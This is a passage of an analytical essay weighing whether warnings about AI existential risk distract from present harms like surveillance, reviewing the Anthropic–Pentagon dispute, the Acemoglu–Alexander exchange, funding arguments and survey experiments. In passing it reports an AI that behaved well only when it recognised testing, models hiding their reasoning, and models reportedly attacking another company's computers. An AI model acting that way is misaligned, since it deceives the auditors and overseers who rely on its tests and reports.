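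The dispute is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. It concerns one company, whereas Cegłowski was complaining about the people who ran the large data-collecting businesses of 2016. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. This claim may have been a bargaining tactic, but if true, it suggests that Anthropic was the exception. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which have fought surveillance for decades, also joined briefs supporting the company.

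Anthropic's objection was also narrow. It covered mass surveillance of Americans, leaving out the other 95% of humanity, and Amodei said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He opens his statement by declaring the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He therefore refuses one kind of surveillance and, in the same document, defends another by appealing to a grave danger. This largely fits the justification claim, although the danger he cites is autocracy rather than a runaway machine.

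The appeals court case shows another connection, which neither Cegłowski nor Gray foresaw. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could be enough reason to consider Claude a risk. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The AI safety community has spent years persuading people that advanced AI is opaque and hard to predict, and in this case that idea helped the government against a company that was trying to limit surveillance. The judges weren't approving surveillance, and Anthropic had itself argued that Claude was too unreliable for the uses it prohibited. But people who accept that a technology is dangerous still have to decide who should control it, and judges often defer to the executive on national security.

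Scientific American asked during the dispute whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could hold its ethical lines once its models were running inside classified military networks. Judge Lin's account of the facts gives little reason to think so. The restriction on surveillance was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used Claude, so it had to take the Department's word that the restriction was being obeyed. When Anthropic refused to give up the restriction, the Department went elsewhere.

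Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic, but she noted that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Department could still buy another company's model and use it for any surveillance the law allows.

There is also a serious argument against a supplier having this kind of power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. People who distrust the government on surveillance may be glad that Anthropic refused. But voters cannot remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the same people would probably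 feel differently if a supplier used this power to obstruct a policy they supported.

Thayer's argument and the Department's demand both depend heavily on the word "lawful". A clause that permits all lawful uses protects Americans from surveillance only as well as the law does, and the law lets the government buy the records that Amodei described. A supplier can refuse to help analyse them, but this has an effect only while no other supplier will do it. Congress could stop the government from buying them without a warrant, which would bind the Department whichever model it used.

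## What it takes for one worry to distract from another

Congress meets for a limited number of days, so a bill to stop the government from buying personal records competes for time with every other bill, including others about AI. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school complained in November 2026 about a similar competition for public attention. "Stealing" implies that the attention would otherwise have gone to the immediate threats. People on both sides of the argument often assume they know whether it would have, but this is hard to establish.

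### Less than there would have been

Talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms if it causes them to get less attention or fewer resources than they otherwise would. The claim therefore depends on a comparison with a world without such talk, which nobody can observe.

Distraction in this sense can be justified. A fire alarm distracts students from a lecture, and they are right to leave. So a critic has to show both that talk of superintelligence takes something away from present harms and that those harms deserved it more. Someone who proves that superintelligence is dangerous has answered only the second point.

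The share of coverage given to present harms can fall while the amount grows, so a falling share is not the proof of distraction that people often take it for. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about the risks of AI in one year, 90 on present harms and 10 on superintelligence. The next year they publish 200, with 120 on present harms and 80 on superintelligence. The share on present harms has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent and the share on superintelligence has quadrupled, but readers got 30 more articles about present harms than the year before.

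A defender also can't rule out distraction just because the number of articles on present harms rose from 90 to 120. The right comparison is with what newspapers would have published in the second year if nobody had been talking about superintelligence. If a popular new chatbot would have made AI a big story anyway, they might have run 150 articles on present harms, in which case the talk reduced coverage by 30. If editors became interested only because of the warnings, there might have been 90 again without them, in which case the talk added 30. The published articles are the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which one happened.

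A drop in the number of articles on present harms wouldn't settle the question either. If the number fell from 90 to 70 while a war filled the front pages, it might have fallen to 50 without the extra interest in AI that talk of superintelligence created.

Researchers can make the missing comparison by running experiments or by following real-world trends. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments that showed warnings to some people and not to others, but such experiments cover only individual readers over a short time. In 2023, Erich Grunewald followed real-world trends instead, a method that requires guessing what would have happened otherwise.

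Whether one worry distracts from another also depends on which scarce resource they are supposed to compete for. Newspaper readers have limited time, foundations have limited money, and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. More articles about facial recognition don't give a privacy regulator more staff, so evidence about one of these resources may not apply to the others.

### The editorial in *Nature* and its critics

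The best-known statement of the argument from 2023 is *Nature*'s June editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial complained that executives dominate the discussion and argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which makes conflict with AI weapons more likely.

In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Connelly report that an editorial concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. They objected that the editors had ignored how bad it would be if they were wrong. Price developed this reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2023). The title is a proposed slogan meaning that the more damage something could do, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

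Price's principle is sensible, and people follow it when they insure their houses. But it concerns whether existential risk deserves attention, and the editors were also complaining about what that attention displaces. They could accept the principle and still want the time to be taken from something other than the discussion of biased software. However, they beg the question against Price when they use the word "actual" in their conclusion, because they assume that the larger risk isn't real.

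According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists criticised both the "doomsayers" and the reporters who invite their predictions. They thought the public was being distracted from AI's benefits as well as its present risks. If they are right, ending talk of doom wouldn't necessarily help campaigners against surveillance, because some of the attention might go to positive stories about AI in medicine.

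The philosopher David Thorstad gave a fuller version of the argument on his blog in March 2024. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary, he argued that companies use existential risk to look safety-conscious and reduce pressure over the harm they are doing, while politicians use it to divert attention from their failure to deal with present problems. He also argued that talk of an AI arms race can raise international tension, which is itself a present harm, and that the people most worried about existential risk repeatedly recommend policies at the expense of present needs. Thorstad has worked in the research community he criticises, and he is more specific than most critics about what the money spent on existential risk would otherwise have bought.

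### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
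4. It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. These are the right questions, but some of the answers are thin.

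Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the investment then made people worry. They are probably right about this increase, but their explanation doesn't cover the money that started OpenAI in 2015, when Musk, one of its founders and donors, was already afraid of AI. They add that investment could also pay for work on present harms, but they don't show that much of it did.

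Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives. But a signature doesn't show how much influence someone has, and signing doesn't get a professor a meeting with the president. Swoboda and colleagues also say that executives have always dominated policy discussions, in tobacco and energy for example, because they have power and resources. This explains why politicians listen to the heads of AI companies, but not why those executives warn that their products are dangerous, when tobacco executives played down the danger of theirs. The paper does accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it blames the profit motive.

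Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion is weaker still. They cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called his company's inaccurate and biased AI images "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety, which suggests the company was trying to suppress talk of risk rather than encourage it. But Google was responding to a scandal it couldn't ignore, and a company can apologise for a current product while also warning about future AI. Since three chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, it has been harder to doubt that companies talk publicly about future danger.

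They make a better point about motive. A company that frightened people about the future to avoid regulation would be taking a serious risk, because frightened voters might demand more regulation at once. The size of that risk depends on what governments do. The White House's response that September included voluntary standards, which an AI company has little reason to fear.

Swoboda and colleagues use California as evidence about the effect on politicians. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected partly that smaller, specialised models might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while people around them are discussing catastrophe,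 but not that the discussion took no time away from present harms. A critic could say that California's legislators spent months on a bill that never became law, and ask what else they might have passed in that time.

The reconstruction is also easier to refute than it should be. Its first premise asserts all four effects, so refuting any one of them refutes the premise, but a real critic needs only one effect that does enough damage. The list also omits the most obvious way for one subject to distract from another, which is that people have limited time. Whatever executives say or investors do, time spent on superintelligence can't be spent on surveillance.

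Swoboda and colleagues come closer to this when they discuss the second premise. They write that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", meaning that a gain for one concern needn't be a loss for another. They rely on Grunewald and on the intuition that thinking about a very large risk leads people to consider the many ways it could arise. But they accept that "some" distraction may occur. For example, a developer worried about prejudice might pay to remove racist and toxic text from a model's training data, while a developer worried about a machine seizing power might think this useless. Money spent on one of these problems would do little for the other.

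They find the claim of distraction "largely unsupported", partly because attention to present harms hasn't fallen and in some cases has grown. But this compares the present with the past, and the claim is about how much attention those harms would have received without the talk of existential risk. They also ask critics for proof of causation, while intuition and one blog post seem to be enough for the idea that existential risk draws attention to other risks. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the outcome because it organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Still, whoever says that one thing caused another has to show it, and in January 2025 the critics had offered very little evidence.

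### Dangerous now, dangerous later

In 2021, two writers argued about whether people have a limited supply of worry. That July, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later won a Nobel prize, called for oversight of AI in the *Washington Post*. He argued that AI was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate. MIT News quoted him asking whether companies would use it to "displace and monitor humans" or to help them. He wrote that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now", and ended by telling them to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

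Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021), accused Acemoglu of reasoning that because AI is dangerous now, it can't be dangerous later. Alexander said nobody would accept this reasoning about the climate, since hurricanes and wildfires today are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. He added that an economist wouldn't dismiss a warning of economic collapse because share prices had fallen half a per cent the day before.

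The inference is as bad as Alexander says, but Acemoglu didn't rely on it alone. In a passage Alexander quotes, Acemoglu says that nearly all progress had been on narrow tasks and that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning. This was a brief argument that superintelligence was far away, though it looks much weaker now. One can also read "stop worrying" as advice about priorities. On that reading, Acemoglu needed to show that worrying about superintelligence used up something that could have gone to workers and citizens, not that superintelligence was impossible.

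Alexander then questioned whether the harm Acemoglu found "most ominous", AI's effect on employment, was present at all. Acemoglu's own research had found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but had found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu admitted that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but he wanted people to understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. The AI safety community gives almost the same reason for studying superintelligence. Some of the harms now called "present" were also forecasts when critics first listed them.

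Alexander agreed that AI was helping China watch the Uyghurs and called this "real and extremely bad". But he added that electricity helped too, by powering the cameras and databases, and he wondered how government oversight could restrain a surveillance state that the government itself runs. His question is a good one for anyone who proposes only more oversight. His comparison with electricity is weaker, because people do regulate some uses of electrical equipment, such as tapping telephones.

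Alexander thought the two camps should be allies. He recalled a conference at Asilomar where leading researchers from both had agreed on a joint agenda, and gave the example of research into how AI systems reach their decisions. Such research might show why a program recommends refusing someone parole, and later whether a much more powerful system is hiding its real goals. He also admitted that he found much of the research on present harms unconvincing, though he stressed that he wasn't speaking for the AI safety community. That admission might lead some people in AI ethics to doubt the offer of an alliance.

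### Complements and substitutes

Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu by saying that the public has only so much interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment and autonomous weapons. Alexander answered the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). He wrote that if worries competed this way, people would make the same complaint about other subjects, and he invented six examples.

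Alexander had never heard anyone argue that we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, and he would have been startled to see this argument in a major newspaper. The same was true of arguments for worrying about new variants of COVID in poor countries instead of Republican obstruction in Congress, about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about people dying of pneumonia today instead of preparing for pandemics. It was also true of arguments for objecting to lobbying by fossil fuel companies instead of drug companies, or to racism against Uyghurs in China instead of black people in America.

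Alexander borrowed an explanation from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one brings more of the other, and substitutes if it brings less. Police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, since anyone who hears about either becomes readier to believe that police misbehave. Congress and COVID are so unrelated that concern about one doesn't affect concern about the other, even though they technically compete for newspaper space. Closely related subjects could be complements or substitutes, and it is hard to tell which in advance. But Alexander couldn't think of another pair that people treated as substitutes, and he found it suspicious that present and future risks from AI would be the only such pair.

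The model is useful because it turns a quarrel about priorities into a question we can answer with evidence. The six parallels are less convincing, because they show only that people rarely complain about such trade-offs in public. Alexander himself suggests that charities and campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another's causes, which they break only when they think the other cause is worthless. If so, causes could compete a great deal without many public complaints.

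Some people openly weigh one cause against another. Effective altruists regularly tell donors that a given sum would do more good in one cause than in another, and Alexander remembered an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) doesn't dismiss concern about AGI, but it objects that ideas like AGI receive "outsized attention" when powerful models already need governing.

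Campaigns, newsrooms and legislatures also choose between worries without announcing it. A campaign group with ten employees can't spend the same week answering a government consultation on superintelligence and preparing a lawsuit over facial recognition. A health ministry has to choose between stockpiling vaccines for the next pandemic and treating pneumonia this winter. An international summit lasts a day or two, so sessions on one subject leave less time for others. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk, but they call this normal for an international meeting and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. That may be a good defence of the agenda, but it implies that the agenda had to leave something out.

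Newsrooms are more flexible, at least over time. A newspaper has only one front page a day, and an editor with a single technology reporter has to choose where to send her. But if readers become more interested in AI, the editor can hire another reporter. Suppose warnings of extinction lead a newspaper to drop 30 articles about hiring software and facial recognition, but the new interest in AI then leads it to commission 50 others on the same subjects. Present harms gained 20 articles, so the two topics were complements overall even though they competed for space. Someone who noticed only the 30 missing articles would sincerely report that superintelligence had distracted the newspaper from present harms.

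Gray had predicted this sort of gain in 2017, in his reply to Cegłowski for MIRI. He thought people who noticed one danger would probably become more aware of related ones. He gave no evidence, and the opposite could also happen. Someone who has just heard that AI might kill everybody may find a wrongly rejected job application trivial by comparison.

Gray also argued that the problems of very capable AI look harder than those of present systems and so need more time. If they turn out to be easy, he said, "we lose very little by starting early", but if they are difficult, we could lose a great deal by starting late. This argument works if the early researchers would otherwise have done nothing important. If some of them would have investigated police databases, we also lose whatever they would have found, and the argument depends on that loss being small.

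### Where the money would go

Alexander thought a trade-off was more plausible for money than for attention, because a charity can't spend the same dollar twice. But he denied that ending work on superintelligence would help present harms. He said the money came from organisations such as the Long-Term Future Fund and from people like Musk. If the work ended, he said, the fund would turn to nuclear war, pandemics or some other existential risk, and Musk would spend his money on "a giant tunnel through the moon" or something equally odd. Neither would fund research on biased algorithms, because they had never been interested in it. Alexander suggested that Acemoglu might do better to take money from other campaigns about unemployment, whose donors already cared about jobs.

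This argument addresses what would happen otherwise, which most contributions to the debate don't. Thorstad gave some evidence against part of it on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. He said that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", from saving lives at about $5,000 each to AI safety. So at least some of the donors hadn't always focused on existential risk, and their money could go back to global health.

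The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, so "billions" looks too high, at least for that year. About $136 million came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which gave just over twice as much to global health. At Thorstad's cost per life saved, $136 million would save about 27,000 lives. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion, more than 800 times the total for AI safety.

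If Thorstad is right, belief in superintelligence does serious harm by diverting money that would mostly have helped people with malaria. Malaria is a present problem, but it has nothing to do with AI. Campaigners against surveillance would get little of this money either way, so Thorstad's evidence on this point supports Alexander's conclusion but undermines his reason for it.

Thorstad's other complaint bears more directly on the harms of AI. He said that people worried about extinction had captured the term "AI safety", which ought to include dangers such as military AI and massive theft of information by foreign governments. If a donor or a government sets aside $10 million for "AI safety" without a particular danger in mind, Alexander's answer fails, because whoever defines the term decides where the money goes. The same could be true inside an AI company that must divide one safety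 budget between testing for rogue behaviour and protecting users' privacy. Thorstad gave no figures for how much money is undecided in this way. There was probably much less of it in 2021, when Alexander was writing, than there is now that governments have taken up the subject.

Funding influences what researchers work on. Thorstad began working on longtermism in 2020 because a research post at Oxford required it, and he says "it was mostly a job". He has since taken several grants from funders of such work, and he says their money has a lot of influence in universities, which have little of their own. His career only partly supports his argument, because he used the jobs and grants to criticise his funders' ideas. But the number of philosophers and computer scientists is limited, and it would be surprising if well-paid posts on existential risk had drawn none of them away from studying present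 harms.

### Work that serves both purposes

Two concerns can compete for attention or money and still benefit from the same work. Richards and colleagues, who think worry about superintelligence is misplaced, argue that addressing present problems such as the military misuse of AI would also reduce long-term dangers. A reader whom Alexander answered in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021) similarly argued that fixing today's problems will certainly teach people something about superintelligence, even though working on superintelligence may not help with today's problems.

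If the reader is right, work on present harms helps with future ones, but work on future harms does little for present ones. Present harms should then come first even for someone who cares only about the future, and talk of superintelligence could still distract from them. Alexander partly agreed, and thought the best reason to concentrate on present systems was that people can't fix a problem until they have examples to study. But researchers can create small examples of future problems in the laboratory, and he mentioned an AI that had learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and misbehaved again afterwards. He would rather examine such a system while it was harmless than wait for one that could "poke back".

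His example has become more relevant, since developers now struggle with models that hide their reasoning, and a model that behaves well only during tests could deceive a privacy auditor as easily as a safety researcher. But a law against buying location data would protect people from surveillance without making a superintelligent machine easier to control. Whether work on AI's present and future dangers is complementary therefore depends on the problem. The overlap is probably smaller for surveillance than for reliability, because many remedies for surveillance limit what people may do with a system that works perfectly.

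### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu's public statements have changed since 2021. In an interview with Fortune in June 2026, he called AGI "not just a theoretical issue" because productivity forecasts depend on it, though he doubted that it was close. In August he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that you would need your "head in the sand" to think current AI merely parrots its training data. He criticised both people who deny AI's abilities and people who think everything will work out fine. He also said that social media pushes people to escalate every subject because escalation gets attention.

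He still thinks that talk of AGI does harm. In an essay from July, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), he argued that hype and extreme fear mislead people about how to develop and use AI. He gave an ideological attachment to AGI as one reason the industry is obsessed with automation when it could be building tools that help workers, such as a program that shows teachers where students are likely to have difficulty. He wanted the discussion to move from AGI to what AI could do for workers, and he proposed a tax on digital advertising, the business that Zuboff holds responsible for much of today's surveillance.

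This version of the argument is closer to Cegłowski's than to the *Nature* editorial's, because it concerns what engineers and executives choose to build. Surveys of newspaper readers could hardly refute it. To support it, someone would have to show that companies would have built more tools for workers if their leaders hadn't believed in AGI. That would be difficult, since Acemoglu also blames the companies' established business models and market dominance.

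After the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, he welcomed the warnings from inside the companies. In *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan*, a Norwegian essay published by Agenda Magasin in October 2026, he wrote that safety staff had resigned or "finally!" admitted that the race to extend AI's abilities was irresponsible. The essay's full title compares AI to a car with an engine but no steering or brakes. In 2021 he had told readers to stop worrying about a machine out of control. He was now worried about one himself, though he didn't think it was superintelligent.

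*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces the questions that Acemoglu posted online, beginning with whether the problem is superintelligence or what he calls "distorted intelligence". He thought the choice of policy depended on the answer. Acemoglu argued that people mistake goal-driven, autonomous behaviour for intelligence, although plants and insects behave this way too. In his view, real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings, and the laboratories may be producing something impressive that has neither quality.

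Misidentifying the problem with AI could do damage even if public attention to AI stayed the same. When people say that a model's behaviour conflicts with human objectives, Acemoglu asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" A facial recognition system may do what the police force that bought it wants and still harm the people it monitors. Inspectors who looked only for systems that act against their owners' wishes would find nothing wrong with it.

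## Do warnings of catastrophe change what people worry about?

If warnings about superintelligence distract people from other dangers, people who have just read several warnings should worry less about biased software or lost jobs than people who have read none. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis afterward to fit the results.

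### The headlines and the questions

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. The second read about immediate dangers, the third read about benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

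In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In May they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

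In the third experiment, in June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions as a check on the earlier results. They rated every statement about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, whereas participants in the first two experiments rated only one statement of each kind. Nobody took part more than once.

### What the headlines changed

In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms, but this follows only if being concerned about something means thinking it likely. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concern and perceived likelihood are different. A homeowner may worry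 more about a fire than a blocked drain, although the drain is far more likely to cause trouble.

The equal impact ratings are odd, because participants had to assume that the outcome had happened, and extinction would presumably be worse than unemployment. Perhaps they rated anything serious near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate extinction higher. If so, these ratings are a poor measure of how much more one risk matters to someone than another.

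The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when it is below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, we would expect three or four to pass that test by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
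|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
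| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are increases, but only the one from February is clearly more than chance.

The best evidence for distraction in these experiments is the only decrease, which came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

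However, the June experiment found a slight increase. Judging by its published figures, a decrease of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so any decrease among Americans is probably small. The experiment didn't repeat the May one exactly, because it had no British participants and everyone rated all the statements. The May result could be due to chance, to something particular about British readers, or to the way Hoes and Gilardi presented the statements.

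The article's title therefore slightly overstates its findings. Hoes and Gilardi describe them more fairly in the text, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems.

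### Whether this applies to surveillance

Hoes and Gilardi discuss bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses as immediate harms. Their article doesn't mention surveillance or privacy, though the complete list of statements is in their preregistration documents. Anyone who cites the article in an argument about surveillance assumes that people respond to surveillance as they do to the other harms.

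Hoes and Gilardi's statistical analysis of the ratings gives that assumption some support. Existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, which suggests that people who take one immediate harm seriously tend to take others seriously too. But surveillance, unlike bias and job losses, is also a possible remedy for catastrophe, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about the freedom tags. A frightening headline could leave someone just as aware of surveillance but more willing to put up with it, and questions about capability, likelihood and impact wouldn't detect this.

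*Paper Summary* describes a somewhat more relevant study, of American and Dutch participants. Items from the mass media raised their awareness of existential risk from AI but did not increase the proportion who endorsed military involvement in AI development. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that alarm about AI will make people turn to the security services. However, someone who opposes military involvement might still support letting the police read suspects' messages.

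### What five headlines can't test

By 2024 the people in the control group had lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured only the effect of five more headlines. If the publicity of 2023 had already made people care less, or more, about bias, it would have affected all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

The participants also read the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey, so their answers can't show whether the effect lasted a week or how seeing such headlines every day for a year would affect someone. They also can't show how people reacted in 2026, when the warnings came with reports that models had attacked another company's computers.

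A participant could rate extinction and job losses nine out of ten each, then write to a legislator about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some evidence on priorities. Participants in the first two experiments ranked outcomes, and the researchers also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development. But they tested the distraction hypothesis with the separate ratings, which let people rate every danger highly.

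The survey also reminded every participant of immediate harms by asking about them, a reminder that newspaper readers don't get. If a story about extinction replaces one about police cameras, a reader may never learn about the cameras, even though she would have been worried if asked. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing, so it can't show whether this happens.

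Finally, Hoes and Gilardi recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but did not study editors, donors, legislators or the technology executives whom Cegłowski had in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if the officials following those plans were as worried about bias as before.

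### An hour of argument

Other research on these warnings has focused on whether they persuade people. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, for example, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI risk or, as a control, no article. The experiment tested whether predictions of doom persuade people better than a more hopeful tone, and which kind of article builds support for regulation.

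In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer exposure than a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares surveyed them before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

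Survey respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Newcomers changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

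People who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. Kestin and Soares mention a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The event had no control group, and the speaker helped measure its effect. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with him.

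The survey contained no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether the newcomers became less interested in them. Asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards. But people can agree with that without caring less about other problems. With two more questions, perhaps on surveillance and job losses, Kestin and Soares could have run a small test of whether spending an hour thinking about extinction distracts people from present harms.

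### When experts have to choose

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give their judgements anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In one question, the experts had to choose, from 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them for the years to 2030.

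If the experts had spread their choices evenly, no risk would have received more than 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" at 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality and AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to spread copies of itself, each received 21.6%.

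So about as many experts chose the category that includes surveillance as chose the one that includes much of what people fear from superintelligence. But the surveillance category also includes propaganda and censorship, and we can't tell from the total how many experts chose it because of surveillance. "Loss of privacy", which covers AI that leaks personal information or infers it without consent, was a separate option and didn't make the top five.

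The experts also estimated how severe each risk would be, but only for risks in their own fields. On a scale from 1 to 5, and assuming no additional efforts to reduce the risks, the five highest averages were almost identical:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
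| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

In this study, "catastrophic" harm includes not only extinction but also more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These estimates may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

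The experts probably weren't split between half who worried only about rogue machines and half who worried only about the misuse of data, though an average could hide such a split. Saeri and colleagues report that 125 experts claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals and 106 in privacy. Adding up the figures for all 24 risks shows that the average expert claimed expertise in more than eight. The study sorted the risks into seven groups of at most six, so the typical expert claimed expertise in at least two different kinds of danger.

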